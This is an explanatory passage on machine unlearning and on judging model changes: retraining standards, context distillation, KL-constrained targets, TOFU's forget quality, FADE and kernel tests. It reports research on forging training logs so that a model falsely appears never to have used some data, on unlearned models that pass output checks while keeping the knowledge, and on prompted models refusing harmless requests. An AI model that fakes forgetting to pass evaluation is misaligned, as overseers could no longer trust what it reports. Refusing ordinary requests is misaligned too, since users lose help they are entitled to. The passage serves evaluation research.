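The definition is therefore still usable, since retraining always satisfies it and so do some designs that need less computation. The results rule out a guarantee for someone who has only a downloaded model and a list of things to forget. That person may still get a useful change, but should not describe it as equivalent to retraining. To make the definition clear for models trained in stages, the developer should say which order of stages the retrained model follows.

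### Why the weights cannot prove it

Suppose the developer does retrain, and Halloran asks for proof. Thudi and colleagues argue that the weights cannot provide it, because training with or without her article can produce the same weights.

At each training step, the software averages the corrections computed from a batch of examples, and two quite different batches can give almost the same average. In what Thudi and colleagues call forging, a developer with a training log goes to each step that used the article and looks for a batch without it that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. If the developer finds a substitute for every such step, the revised log describes a plausible training run that never used the article but ends in the same model.

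They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the new weights were about 0.000001 away from the real ones. Even with a pool of only 1,000 images to draw from, a sixtieth of the full set, the error stayed below 0.0001. They forged only individual steps rather than a whole training run, and they accept that a stricter check might catch their method.

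*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that data capable of forging a training step become extremely rare as the permitted error shrinks. It also cites evidence that small rounding errors grow during training until exact replication is infeasible. But rarity is limited protection against a developer who is searching for such data, and Thudi and colleagues used random search to find batches close enough to pass a tolerant check.

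Thudi and colleagues conclude that defining forgetting by closeness to a retrained model's weights makes no sense, because the original model could pass without any change. This objection is strong against comparing one set of weights with another, but weaker against the (ε, δ) definition, which describes how a procedure behaves over many runs. A developer who picks batches to imitate the effect of Halloran's article is still using the article, and is not following the retraining procedure. However, Halloran has only one model, and she cannot tell from it which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues would have the developer commit to a particular algorithm and let an outsider audit whether it ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also states that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, and proposes replacing the unknown retrained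 model with a statistical test of the outputs.

### Similar outputs, different internals

Comparing outputs can also miss internal differences. Yong and colleagues point out that some differences in the internal representation a network's last layer receives have no effect on its output. Shifting the representation of every forgotten example in a direction that has no such effect would leave the outputs identical to a retrained model's, even though the internal representations differed.

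To see whether something similar happens in practice, they applied seven forgetting methods to a classifier that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, and compared the results with their ten retrained models. SSD, a method that weakens selected weights, left the classifier with 0 per cent accuracy on aeroplanes and 97 per cent on everything else, much like a retrained model. Internally, however, its similarity to the retrained models on aeroplanes was 0.60, close to the original model's 0.58. The retrained models' similarity to one another ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. All seven methods fell outside that range, while an eleventh retrained model, kept aside as a check, fell inside it.

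The difference made aeroplanes easier to recover after SSD. When the researchers froze each classifier's internals and trained a new last layer, the SSD classifier recognised 70 per cent of the aeroplanes, compared with 45 per cent for a retrained model. They also fine-tuned the classifiers on five forgotten pictures. The SSD classifier reached 90 per cent accuracy on aeroplanes after 25 to 35 passes through the pictures. Seven of the ten retrained models took 44 to 48 passes, and the other three did not reach it.

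Unusual internals do not always make the knowledge easy to recover. A method called Amnesiac had an internal similarity of only 0.09, but its classifier did not relearn aeroplanes in any of three attempts. The outputs also differed in some respects. An attack that tries to recognise training data from outputs scored 26 per cent on a retrained model, 5 per cent after SSD and 40 per cent after another method, SCRUB, so a finer test of outputs might have caught some of the differences. The study covers image classifiers that had to forget a whole category, which is a very different task from making a chatbot forget one person. Yong and colleagues present the internal comparison as a diagnostic and do not insist that every forgetting method should pass it. The comparison matters most when a developer releases the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model.

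### Held-out data as a stand-in

A developer who lacks the resources to retrain even one model can use held-out data instead, meaning examples the original model never saw. If the changed model responds to the forget set as it does to held-out data, it may be behaving as though it had never seen the forget set.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, turn this idea into a training method for image classifiers. If a batch of pictures to be forgotten contains two cats and a dog, for example, they pick two cats and a dog from the held-out data, run the original model on them and average its predictions. They then train the model to give that average for each picture to be forgotten, while continuing to train it on the retain set. A retrained model would still classify cats correctly, so the method avoids teaching the model to get them wrong.

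The method needs labelled held-out pictures from the same source as the training data, with enough in every category to match each batch. It also takes its target from the original model, which has seen the forgotten pictures. Mirlach and colleagues expected averaging over unseen pictures to remove most of the forgotten pictures' influence, and their tests supported this when the forget set was a random sample.

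Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, use held-out data to check whether a model has forgotten a set of examples. They split a group of examples into two random halves and measure how strongly the model's internal responses to one half depend statistically on its responses to the other. Training on a group tends to strengthen this dependence. They count forgetting as successful if the dependence for the forget set is closer to the level for held-out data than to the level for data the model is known to have trained on.

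They tested the check on retrained models, for which they knew the right answer. On one set of images with a hundred categories, it scored between 0.97 and 1 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With a different network, a simpler set of images and groups of 400 images, it scored as low as 0.45, which is no better than guessing. Larger groups usually gave better results. The approach assumes that the forget set is a random sample of the training data and that the developer has kept some training and test data for comparison.

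The article about Halloran breaks most of these assumptions. It is a single document chosen for its subject. Its nearest held-out equivalent might be an article about another obscure piano tuner whom the model has never read about. But if a second website mentions Halloran, a retrained model would know more about her than about the other tuner, so matching the held-out article would make the model forget more than retraining would.

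## What can serve as the standard when no such model exists?

A retrained model can serve as the standard for the article about Halloran, at least in principle, but a new refusal style has no equivalent. A developer could delete every lecture from the training data and retrain, but nobody knows how the resulting model would refuse, and it might not refuse as the developer wants. The developer therefore has to construct a standard. One option is to use the original model's behaviour under written instructions. Another is to state a requirement and look for the smallest change to the original model that meets it.

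### The original model with instructions

Suppose the developer puts an instruction in front of every conversation: "When you decline a request, do it in a sentence or two and don't moralise." The original model with this instruction, called the prompted model, shows how the changed model should behave. The developer can train the model to behave that way without the instruction, which saves computation and hides the wording from users. Researchers call this context distillation. The prompted model is called the teacher, and the model in training is called the student.

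Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique at Anthropic. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They trained the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's predictions and its own. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

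KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every possible response x, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher refuses briefly 90 per cent of the time and lectures 10 per cent of the time, while the student does each half the time, the divergence of teacher from student is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

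Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters. KL(teacher ‖ student) is infinite if the student never gives a response that the teacher sometimes gives. KL(student ‖ teacher) is infinite if the student sometimes gives a response that the teacher never gives.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt would not have the same effect as giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, but it doesn't start its next text at 64. Similarly, fine-tuning on a memo about brief refusals might mainly teach a model to write memos rather than to refuse briefly.

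Later versions differ in who writes the practice responses. In the off-policy form, defined in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes them and the student learns to predict them. In the on-policy form, the student writes them without seeing the instructions, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the on-policy form with KL(student ‖ teacher). They note that this makes the student concentrate on what the teacher is likely to write and ignore rarer possibilities. That helps with medical questions, but if the teacher offers an alternative in one refusal out of ten, the student could stop doing so. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a similar narrowing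 for a related method.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained a student on the instructions for ten language tasks. Its average ROUGE-L score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher scored 43.4, which they describe as generally an upper bound. Ye and colleagues often found that the student outscored the teacher. On medical questions, one small Llama model scored 59.4 per cent without instructions, 66.4 with them and 76.3 after distillation. They suggest that, in some of their experiments, the extra practice questions taught the student something the teacher had not seen. Outscoring the teacher is welcome when questions have right answers. But when the target is a refusal style, a student that departs from the teacher has not met the standard, and the developer needs some other reason to call the result better.

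### What the trained model inherits

A student that matches its teacher also copies the teacher's faults, including those caused by gaps in the teacher's instructions. The instructions Askell and colleagues used included no conversation in which the assistant refused a dangerous request. Their models often avoided harm anyway, apparently by extending the assistant's character to new situations. Where the instructions don't cover a case, the standard is whatever the teacher infers. A teacher told not to moralise might also stop giving a helpline number to someone who asks about a lethal dose, and a student that matched it perfectly would omit the number too.

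The choice of training prompts can also leave a gap. Snell and colleagues taught a student to do one of four tasks depending on a number in the prompt, but at first each number always appeared with the same kind of text. The student scored 68 per cent with the right number. When the number called for a different task, it still scored 61 per cent on the text's usual task, so it was relying mostly on the text. Mixing the kinds of text cut that score to 16 per cent, while the score with the right number was 70 per cent. Similarly, if all the developer's training prompts are about burglary, the student may learn to be brief only about burglary.

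Prompted models also exaggerate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, describes distilling safety instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Given a longer instruction of this kind, the model refused to write a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was faked, and lectured the user on how harmful and disrespectful spreading conspiracy theories can be. Meta's researchers found that the model tended to overemphasise the instructions, giving vague answers and refusing harmless requests. They therefore distilled only on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and kept a new response only if a separate model scored it higher than the original. *Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, used a teacher model with a written character description in its prompt. The researchers noticed similar overacting when they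 prompted two of their three small models. Irrelevant details in a prompt can also affect the results. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that including a name or a colour in a persona prompt, for example, frequently made even the largest models perform worse.

Prompted models don't always follow their instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted between 660 and 1,330 violations per model in a test of business instructions, with GPT-5 at the lower end. If the prompted model serves as the teacher and still lectures in 5 per cent of its refusals, a student that does the same has met the standard. The developer should therefore check that the prompted model's behaviour is acceptable before training another model to copy it.

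The developer should also keep the teacher fixed. Some methods use the same weights for the teacher and the student, so the teacher changes with every update. Ye and colleagues tested both arrangements on a puzzle game, and the student reached 53.9 per cent with a frozen teacher and 18.8 per cent with a changing one. A changing teacher also makes progress hard to interpret, since the gap between them can close because the teacher got worse. For this reason *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a model with and without a rubric in its prompt, first checks that the version with the rubric stays good.

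Even a perfect match doesn't show how the model will behave if the instructions return, for example because a business customer writes similar ones. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled models the instructions they had learned from. In 8 of 14 set-ups, accuracy fell and the models often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the instructions. Standard training compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no instructions, so it doesn't constrain the student's behaviour when the instructions reappear. Adding a term that penalised differences between the student's answers with and without instructions reduced this harm in 12 set-ups, with an average reduction of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

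### The smallest change that meets a requirement

The other constructed standard needs no instructions. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from requirements on the output distribution. A requirement can apply to every response ("all texts are about sport") or to a share of them ("half the texts mention a female character"). Many distributions will usually meet the requirements, and Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the original model:

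p = the distribution c that minimises KL(c ‖ a), among all c that meet the requirements

Here *a* is the original model's output distribution. The developer doesn't have to list everything that should stay the same, because any unnecessary departure from the original adds to the divergence.

Suppose a model refuses with a lecture 60 per cent of the time, briefly 30 per cent of the time, and briefly while offering an alternative 10 per cent of the time. The developer requires lectures to fall to 10 per cent. The table shows the original distribution and three others that meet the requirement.

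| Distribution | Lecture | Brief | Brief with an alternative | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Closest solution | 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.55 nats |
| More alternatives | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.68 nats |
| No alternatives | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.81 nats |

In the closest solution, the two brief kinds share the remaining 90 per cent in their original ratio of three to one. Its divergence is

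0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6) + 0.675 × ln(0.675 / 0.3) + 0.225 × ln(0.225 / 0.1) ≈ 0.55

The last distribution in the table also meets the requirement, and a developer who counted only lectures would rate it equally well. But the model would no longer tell anyone that the police can check on a neighbour. This distribution ranks lower under the smallest-change definition because it removes a useful kind of response when the requirement doesn't call for that.

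Khalifa and colleagues show that the closest solution is unique, and that any other distribution c with the required averages satisfies

KL(c ‖ a) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ a)

For the version without alternatives, this is 0.81 = 0.26 + 0.55, where the 0.26 nats are the unnecessary part of the change. The closest solution also preserves relative probabilities within each kind of response. All lectures become one-sixth as likely and all other refusals become 2.25 times as likely, so a brief refusal that was twice as likely as another still is.

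When a requirement has no exceptions, the solution is to discard every response that breaks the rule and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the example, removing all lectures leaves 75 per cent brief refusals and 25 per cent responses with an alternative, a divergence of 0.92 nats from the original distribution. Software that can recognise a lecture can produce this distribution without training, by sampling again whenever the model lectures.

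Training a model to reach the target is harder. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that wrote biographies. Only 7.4 per cent of these were about women. They set a target of 50 per cent and reached about 36 per cent. When they set a target of 40 per cent for scientists, the share rose from 1.5 per cent to about 20 per cent. The model missed both targets, but having an exact standard at least makes the failure clear.

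### Penalties for moving away

Developers who train a model by reward often use a related method. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty matters. Without it, the best strategy is to give only the responses with the highest reward, even if that means the same one every time. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible distribution is

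π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for a response and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof: the quantity that training maximises equals a constant minus β times the divergence from π*, so it is highest when the model matches π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating beliefs in the light of evidence. The original model is the starting belief, and the reward is the evidence.

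If a lecture earns a reward of −1 and any other refusal earns 0, setting β to 0.384 gives the closest solution in the table. With β at 1, the model would still lecture 36 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1 it would almost never lecture. With a penalty, the developer has to choose β and see what share of lectures results, whereas the smallest-change definition lets them choose that share directly.

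Korbak and colleagues point out that setting a target and approximating it are separate steps, and either can fail on its own. If the target is for a model to lecture 10 per cent of the time and it still lectures 20 per cent of the time, training has fallen short. If it reaches 10 per cent but users complain that it has become curt, the target was wrong, and more training won't help.

In practice, the penalty is an imperfect safeguard. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for very positive text, a method with a KL penalty produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards repetition and needs careful tuning. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much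 the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

### Do smaller changes cause fewer side effects?

The case for the smallest change assumes that a model that changes less also loses less of its existing skill. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this with a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit, so many output distributions were equally correct. The divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, predicted the loss of skill at recognising clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also calculated which fully correct distribution was closest to the original, and training on it gave the best trade-off between the new task and the old skill.

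The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit, and notes that a larger divergence doesn't always mean a greater loss. A small divergence is encouraging, but the developer still has to test the abilities that matter.

### When the smallest change is the wrong aim

Staying close to the original model makes sense only if its behaviour is already good. Suppose 4 per cent of its refusals are brief and insulting. The closest solution makes every brief refusal 2.25 times as likely, so the brief, insulting ones rise to 9 per cent. The biographies show a milder version of the problem. Requiring every biography to be about a scientist gives no reason to write about more women, so Khalifa and colleagues had to add the 50 per cent target as a separate requirement.

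The developer may also want more than the requirement specifies. Many people would prefer the distribution in which 45 per cent of refusals offer an alternative, but it is further from the original than the closest solution. The developer could explicitly require more alternatives, or could combine the two standards by making the smallest change to the prompted model's distribution that meets the requirement. If the prompted model lectures in 20 per cent of refusals and splits the rest evenly between the two brief kinds, cutting lectures to 10 per cent in this way gives 45 per cent of each brief kind.

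Divergence also doesn't measure harm, so dangerous responses need their own limit. If the share of responses that explain how to pick the lock rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent while the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats. That is a fortieth of the divergence needed to remove most of the lectures, although the change is far worse.

The requirement itself may be a mistake. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared ways of writing the examples that teach a model to refuse. After training on 1,024 examples containing bare refusals, Llama 3.1 answered about a quarter of harmless questions that sound dangerous. After training on examples containing only the reasons for refusing, it answered 71 per cent of one set of these questions and 64 per cent of another. Both versions complied with at most 3 per cent of harmful requests. Combining refusals with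 reasons helped much less, at 36 per cent on both sets, so simply adding explanations isn't enough. But a developer who counts any explanation as a lecture could train away reasons that help the model tell a burglar from someone locked out of their own flat.

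## How can the outputs of two models be compared?

After choosing a standard, such as a retrained or prompted model, a developer must check whether the changed model's outputs match those of the standard. Nobody can list either model's full output distribution, so some methods compare the probabilities that the two models give to a few prepared answers, while others sample responses from both models and compare the texts.

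### Truth ratios and forget quality

The best-known method comes from TOFU, a 2024 test built on 200 authors invented so that no model could have read about them. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author. When GPT-4 chose the details itself, most of the book titles featured words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on all 4,000 questions and another on everything except the questions about 2, 10 or 20 authors. The second copy serves as the retrained model, and producing it takes little compute because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

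One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The model may have memorised the exact sentence it saw in training, so the researchers test it with a paraphrase: "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." They also prepare five false answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. They then calculate

truth ratio = average score of the five false answers / score of the paraphrased true answer

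The score of an answer with n tokens is P(answer | question)^(1/n). The exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For example, a ten-token answer with probability 0.001 scores about 0.5.

Suppose the true answer scores 0.8 and the false ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answers average 0.4, so the truth ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the model favours the true answer. A model never trained on text about Montenegro might give all six answers about the same score, for a ratio near 1. The formula varies between papers. *GUARD* (2025) averages the false scores by multiplying them together and taking the fifth root, which would make the ratio 0.42 in this example.

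Even a retrained model will favour some true answers by luck, so Maini and colleagues compare the ratios for all the forgotten questions at once. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For any value, such as 0.6, one can work out what share of each model's ratios fall at or below it. The test looks for the value at which the two shares differ most and calls that difference D. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for n questions:

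p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

If 25 per cent of the changed model's ratios are at or below 0.6, compared with 10 per cent of the retrained model's, and this difference is no larger at any other threshold, D is 0.15. For that D, p is about 0.0002 with 400 questions but nearly 0.8 with 40, so scores from forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

TOFU calls this p-value forget quality, and higher is better. Maini and colleagues preferred the KS test to tests that compare only averages, because two sets of ratios can have the same average but different spreads. They preferred ratios to plain probabilities because two models retrained with different random seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer.

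The measure was checked on pairs of models whose training history was known. Comparing two models trained on the same data gave a p-value of 0.90. Comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained without 20 of them gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. With 400 questions, that corresponds to a D of about a third.

They then tried four simple forgetting methods: gradient ascent, two versions of it designed to also preserve behaviour on the retain set, and training the model to say "I don't know". When the task was to forget two authors, none reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual threshold for a statistically significant difference. With more authors, some models scored well but became unusable. Asked about an author's plans, one replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

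A model that produces gibberish can score well because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. TOFU therefore reports a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retain set, real authors and general facts. With a harmonic mean, a single measurement near zero pulls the whole score down.

TOFU is now part of a larger toolkit with 16 measures of forgetting. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who describe the toolkit in *OpenUnlearning*, say that researchers have not agreed on which measures are best. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 measures, including the truth ratio without the KS test, using 30 models that had seen the forgotten facts and 30 that had not. Given one model of each kind, the truth ratio would rank them correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

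The truth ratio did much worse when models were trained again on the forget set. Among changed models that it had classified as having forgotten, one more pass through the forget set moved the ratio very differently than it did for a retrained model. The average was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical movement. The truth ratio is therefore good for identifying models that never learned the facts, but much less reliable for models trained to look as if they hadn't.

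### How the reference answer affects the score

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget two TOFU authors. The model's forget quality improved considerably, but when they asked what one author's parents did for a living, it still replied, exactly as in its training data, that his father was a florist and his mother was a game developer.

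The researchers traced the problem to the paraphrases. The changed model gave these probabilities much like the retrained model's, but it still gave the original sentences a very high probability. When the researchers calculated forget quality from the original answers instead, the score was far lower than before the forgetting. The same model could therefore seem better or worse, depending on which wording of the same fact they used.

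Cho and colleagues describe their scores as base-10 logarithms of p-values, but that can't be right for the −31.05 they give for the original answers. There are only 40 questions about the two authors, and with 40 ratios from each model, the smallest p-value the KS test can give is about 2 × 10⁻²³, whose base-10 logarithm is −22.7. Natural logarithms would fit, and would mean that forget quality was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the original answers and rose from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.007 with the paraphrases. That is still below the threshold of 0.05, so a developer who used the threshold would have rejected the model, but one who took the rise as a sign of progress would have been badly misled.

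Adding more reference answers would help, but the same fact can be expressed in so many ways that no list will cover them all.

### FADE: scoring each model's responses with the other

Cho and colleagues propose replacing prepared answers with the models' own responses. Their measure, FADE, adds two averages:

FADE = average of ln(p_retrained / p_changed) over the retrained model's responses + average of ln(p_changed / p_retrained) over the changed model's responses

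Here p is the probability that each model gives to a response. The two averages estimate the KL divergence in each direction. The first rises when the changed model has lost responses, and the second rises when it has gained new ones, such as gibberish. For the teacher that refuses briefly 90 per cent of the time and the student that does so half the time, the divergences were 0.37 and 0.51 nats, so FADE would be their sum, 0.88.

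For each question, Cho and colleagues drew 100 answers from each model. They also compared retrained models that differed only in their random seeds, to find how low a score they could reasonably expect. None of the five forgetting methods came close to that score. Two, including gradient ascent, moved the model further from the retrained model as training went on, and many of the changed models ended up further away than they started. After forgetting 20 authors with another method, IHL, a model had nearly perfect forget quality and had kept its score for model utility, but it answered "the the the the" when asked about a forgotten author's father.

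A retrained model had no training data about the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author. It guessed that he was a professional videographer about 30 per cent of the time and a respected dermatologist in Taipei about 15 per cent of the time. The changed models, which had learned to avoid the topic instead of guessing, gave each of these answers a probability of less than one in a million.

Cho and colleagues say that retrained models consistently favour the same guesses, but their own figures show more variation. Of two other retrained models, one gave the videographer a probability of about 6 per cent and the other 0.2 per cent. The differences are still tiny compared with those for the changed models.

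The same pattern appeared in image generators. After two methods had removed Van Gogh's style, a classifier no longer recognised it in 98 to 100 per cent of the pictures. But FADE rose from 108 to 328 with one method and to 209 with the other, compared with about 2 between two retrained models. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models produced pictures in a consistent style of their own, while the changed models produced pictures with hardly any style, from which an observer could infer that something had been removed.

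FADE is a good measure of how closely a changed model matches a retrained one, which makes it a poor measure if the aim is for the model to admit honestly that it doesn't know. One changed model answered the question about Hsiao's father with "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." A retrained model would almost never say that, so the answer raises FADE. Large scores are also hard to interpret because the logarithms add up over the tokens of a response. A long stretch of gibberish can therefore score far worse than a short false statement that does more harm.

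### Kernel tests: comparing only the text

FADE needs the probability of every response, which many commercial services don't provide. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs only text. The test was designed for customers of companies that run other people's models. These companies may compress the models to save money, and customers can't easily tell. To check, a customer can collect responses from the service and from the published model and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution. A developer could use the same test to compare a changed model with its standard.

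The test relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues recommend counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. They then calculate a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within model A's responses + average similarity within model B's responses − 2 × average similarity between A's responses and B's

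Suppose two models each answer a question about Ines Halloran twice, and treat each word as a token. Model A replies "She teaches music" and "She teaches maths", which match in two positions. Model B replies "She tunes pianos" both times, so its responses match in three. Each response from A matches each response from B only in the word "She". The MMD is 2 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 3. If both models had the same output distribution, responses from different models would be about as similar as responses from the same model, and the MMD would be close to zero.

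To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the researchers can pool the two models' responses, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. The test compares only responses to the same prompt, so a difference between prompts isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

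In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages and asked them to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They compared ordinary models with versions they had compressed or watermarked. Watermarking adjusts a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. With an average of ten responses per prompt from each model and the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 per cent.

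Some results were well below the median. The test had much less power when the only change was storing the model's weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It detected 4-bit compression of Llama-3.1 8B every time, but 8-bit compression only 8 per cent of the time. For Google's Gemma-2 9B, the figures for 4-bit and 8-bit compression were 12 and 6 per cent, hardly better than the false alarm rate.

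In the summer of 2024 the researchers used the test to audit 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the MMD between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

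### Comparing meaning, style or a single token

Counting matching tokens can make two responses look different when only their wording differs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Its method converts each response into a numerical representation of its meaning, then tests whether responses from different models are as similar as responses from the same model. The test uses random splits to calculate a p-value and also reports an effect size, which indicates how far the responses have shifted. If the test finds no shift, Rauba and colleagues conclude only that this measure of meaning didn't detect one. The test could therefore miss a change in refusal style, because a curt refusal and a gentle one may have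 nearly the same representation.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets, scored each text on stylistic features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and applied the KS test to each feature. This method suits a change like warmth, because it can reveal that responses have become more positive overall even if no single response looks unusual. But testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and a threshold of 0.05 for each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. *You've Changed* reduces this risk with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for 20 features.

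Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the first token of each response in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with random sampling turned off, such a prompt can produce either token, because of rounding and small variations in how the servers run the model. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. They find these prompts by sending nonsense inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

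Checking a model every hour in this way would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for a version of Gao and colleagues' test with similar accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the company had publicly announced that it was sending requests for one Mistral model to another.

### What each method misses

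The table summarises what each method needs and where it is weakest. The first two also need a retrained model, while the others can compare any two models.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (Maini and colleagues) | Probabilities from both models | Six prepared answers per question | Depends on how the answers are worded |
| FADE (Cho and colleagues) | Responses and probabilities from both models | 100 responses per question from each model | Treats harmless and harmful differences alike |
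| Kernel test (Gao and colleagues) | Text only | About ten responses per prompt from each model | Ignores how words combine |
| Similarity of meaning (Rauba and colleagues) | Text, and a model that represents meaning | Several responses per prompt, with the number left to the user | May miss changes of tone |
| Style features (Dima and colleagues) | Text only | Over a thousand texts of each type from each model in their study | Misses any feature that nobody measures |
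| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | First tokens only | 15 short responses per check, after a search for prompts | Shows that a model changed, but not how |

Reducing a response to a single number always discards information. For example, the KS test in TOFU doesn't account for which question each truth ratio came from. Suppose a retrained model happens to do well on questions about one author and badly on questions about another, and the changed model does the reverse because it retains information about the second author. The two sets of truth ratios could be identical, which would give a perfect forget quality of 1.

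The kernel that Gao and colleagues recommend has a similar gap, because it measures only how often each token appears in each position. Suppose someone asks whether two mushrooms are safe to eat. Model A replies "First safe, second deadly" half the time and "First deadly, second safe" the other half. Model B replies "First safe, second safe" half the time and "First deadly, second deadly" the other half. Each word is as common in each position for model A as for model B, so the MMD between them is zero, although only model B says that both mushrooms are safe. Other kernels can detect any difference, given enough responses. One of them counts only exact matches between whole responses, and a small sample of long responses may contain none.

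Results also depend on the prompts. One company's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed Gao and colleagues' test on Wikipedia extracts but failed it on programming problems and general instructions. A developer who wants an assistant to stop lecturing needs prompts that it will refuse, such as questions about burglary, and also ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes, to check for side effects such as curtness.

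Conversely, a test can detect a real difference that doesn't matter. Maini and colleagues compared their retrained model with the original Llama model, which had never seen any of the invented authors. The p-value was 0.003, so by the usual threshold the original model would fail a test of whether it had forgotten some of them. This is probably because it hadn't been fine-tuned on the others either, so it wasn't adapted to questions of this kind.

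Fine-tuning routinely causes such differences. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code for only 42 steps, their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. Chauvin and colleagues' method is even more sensitive. Given one model that had undergone a single step of fine-tuning and one that hadn't, it would tell which was which about 87 per cent of the time. Such tests are useful to a customer who wants to know whether a company has altered a model, but a developer who has just trained a model already knows it has changed and wants to know whether it changed in the right way.

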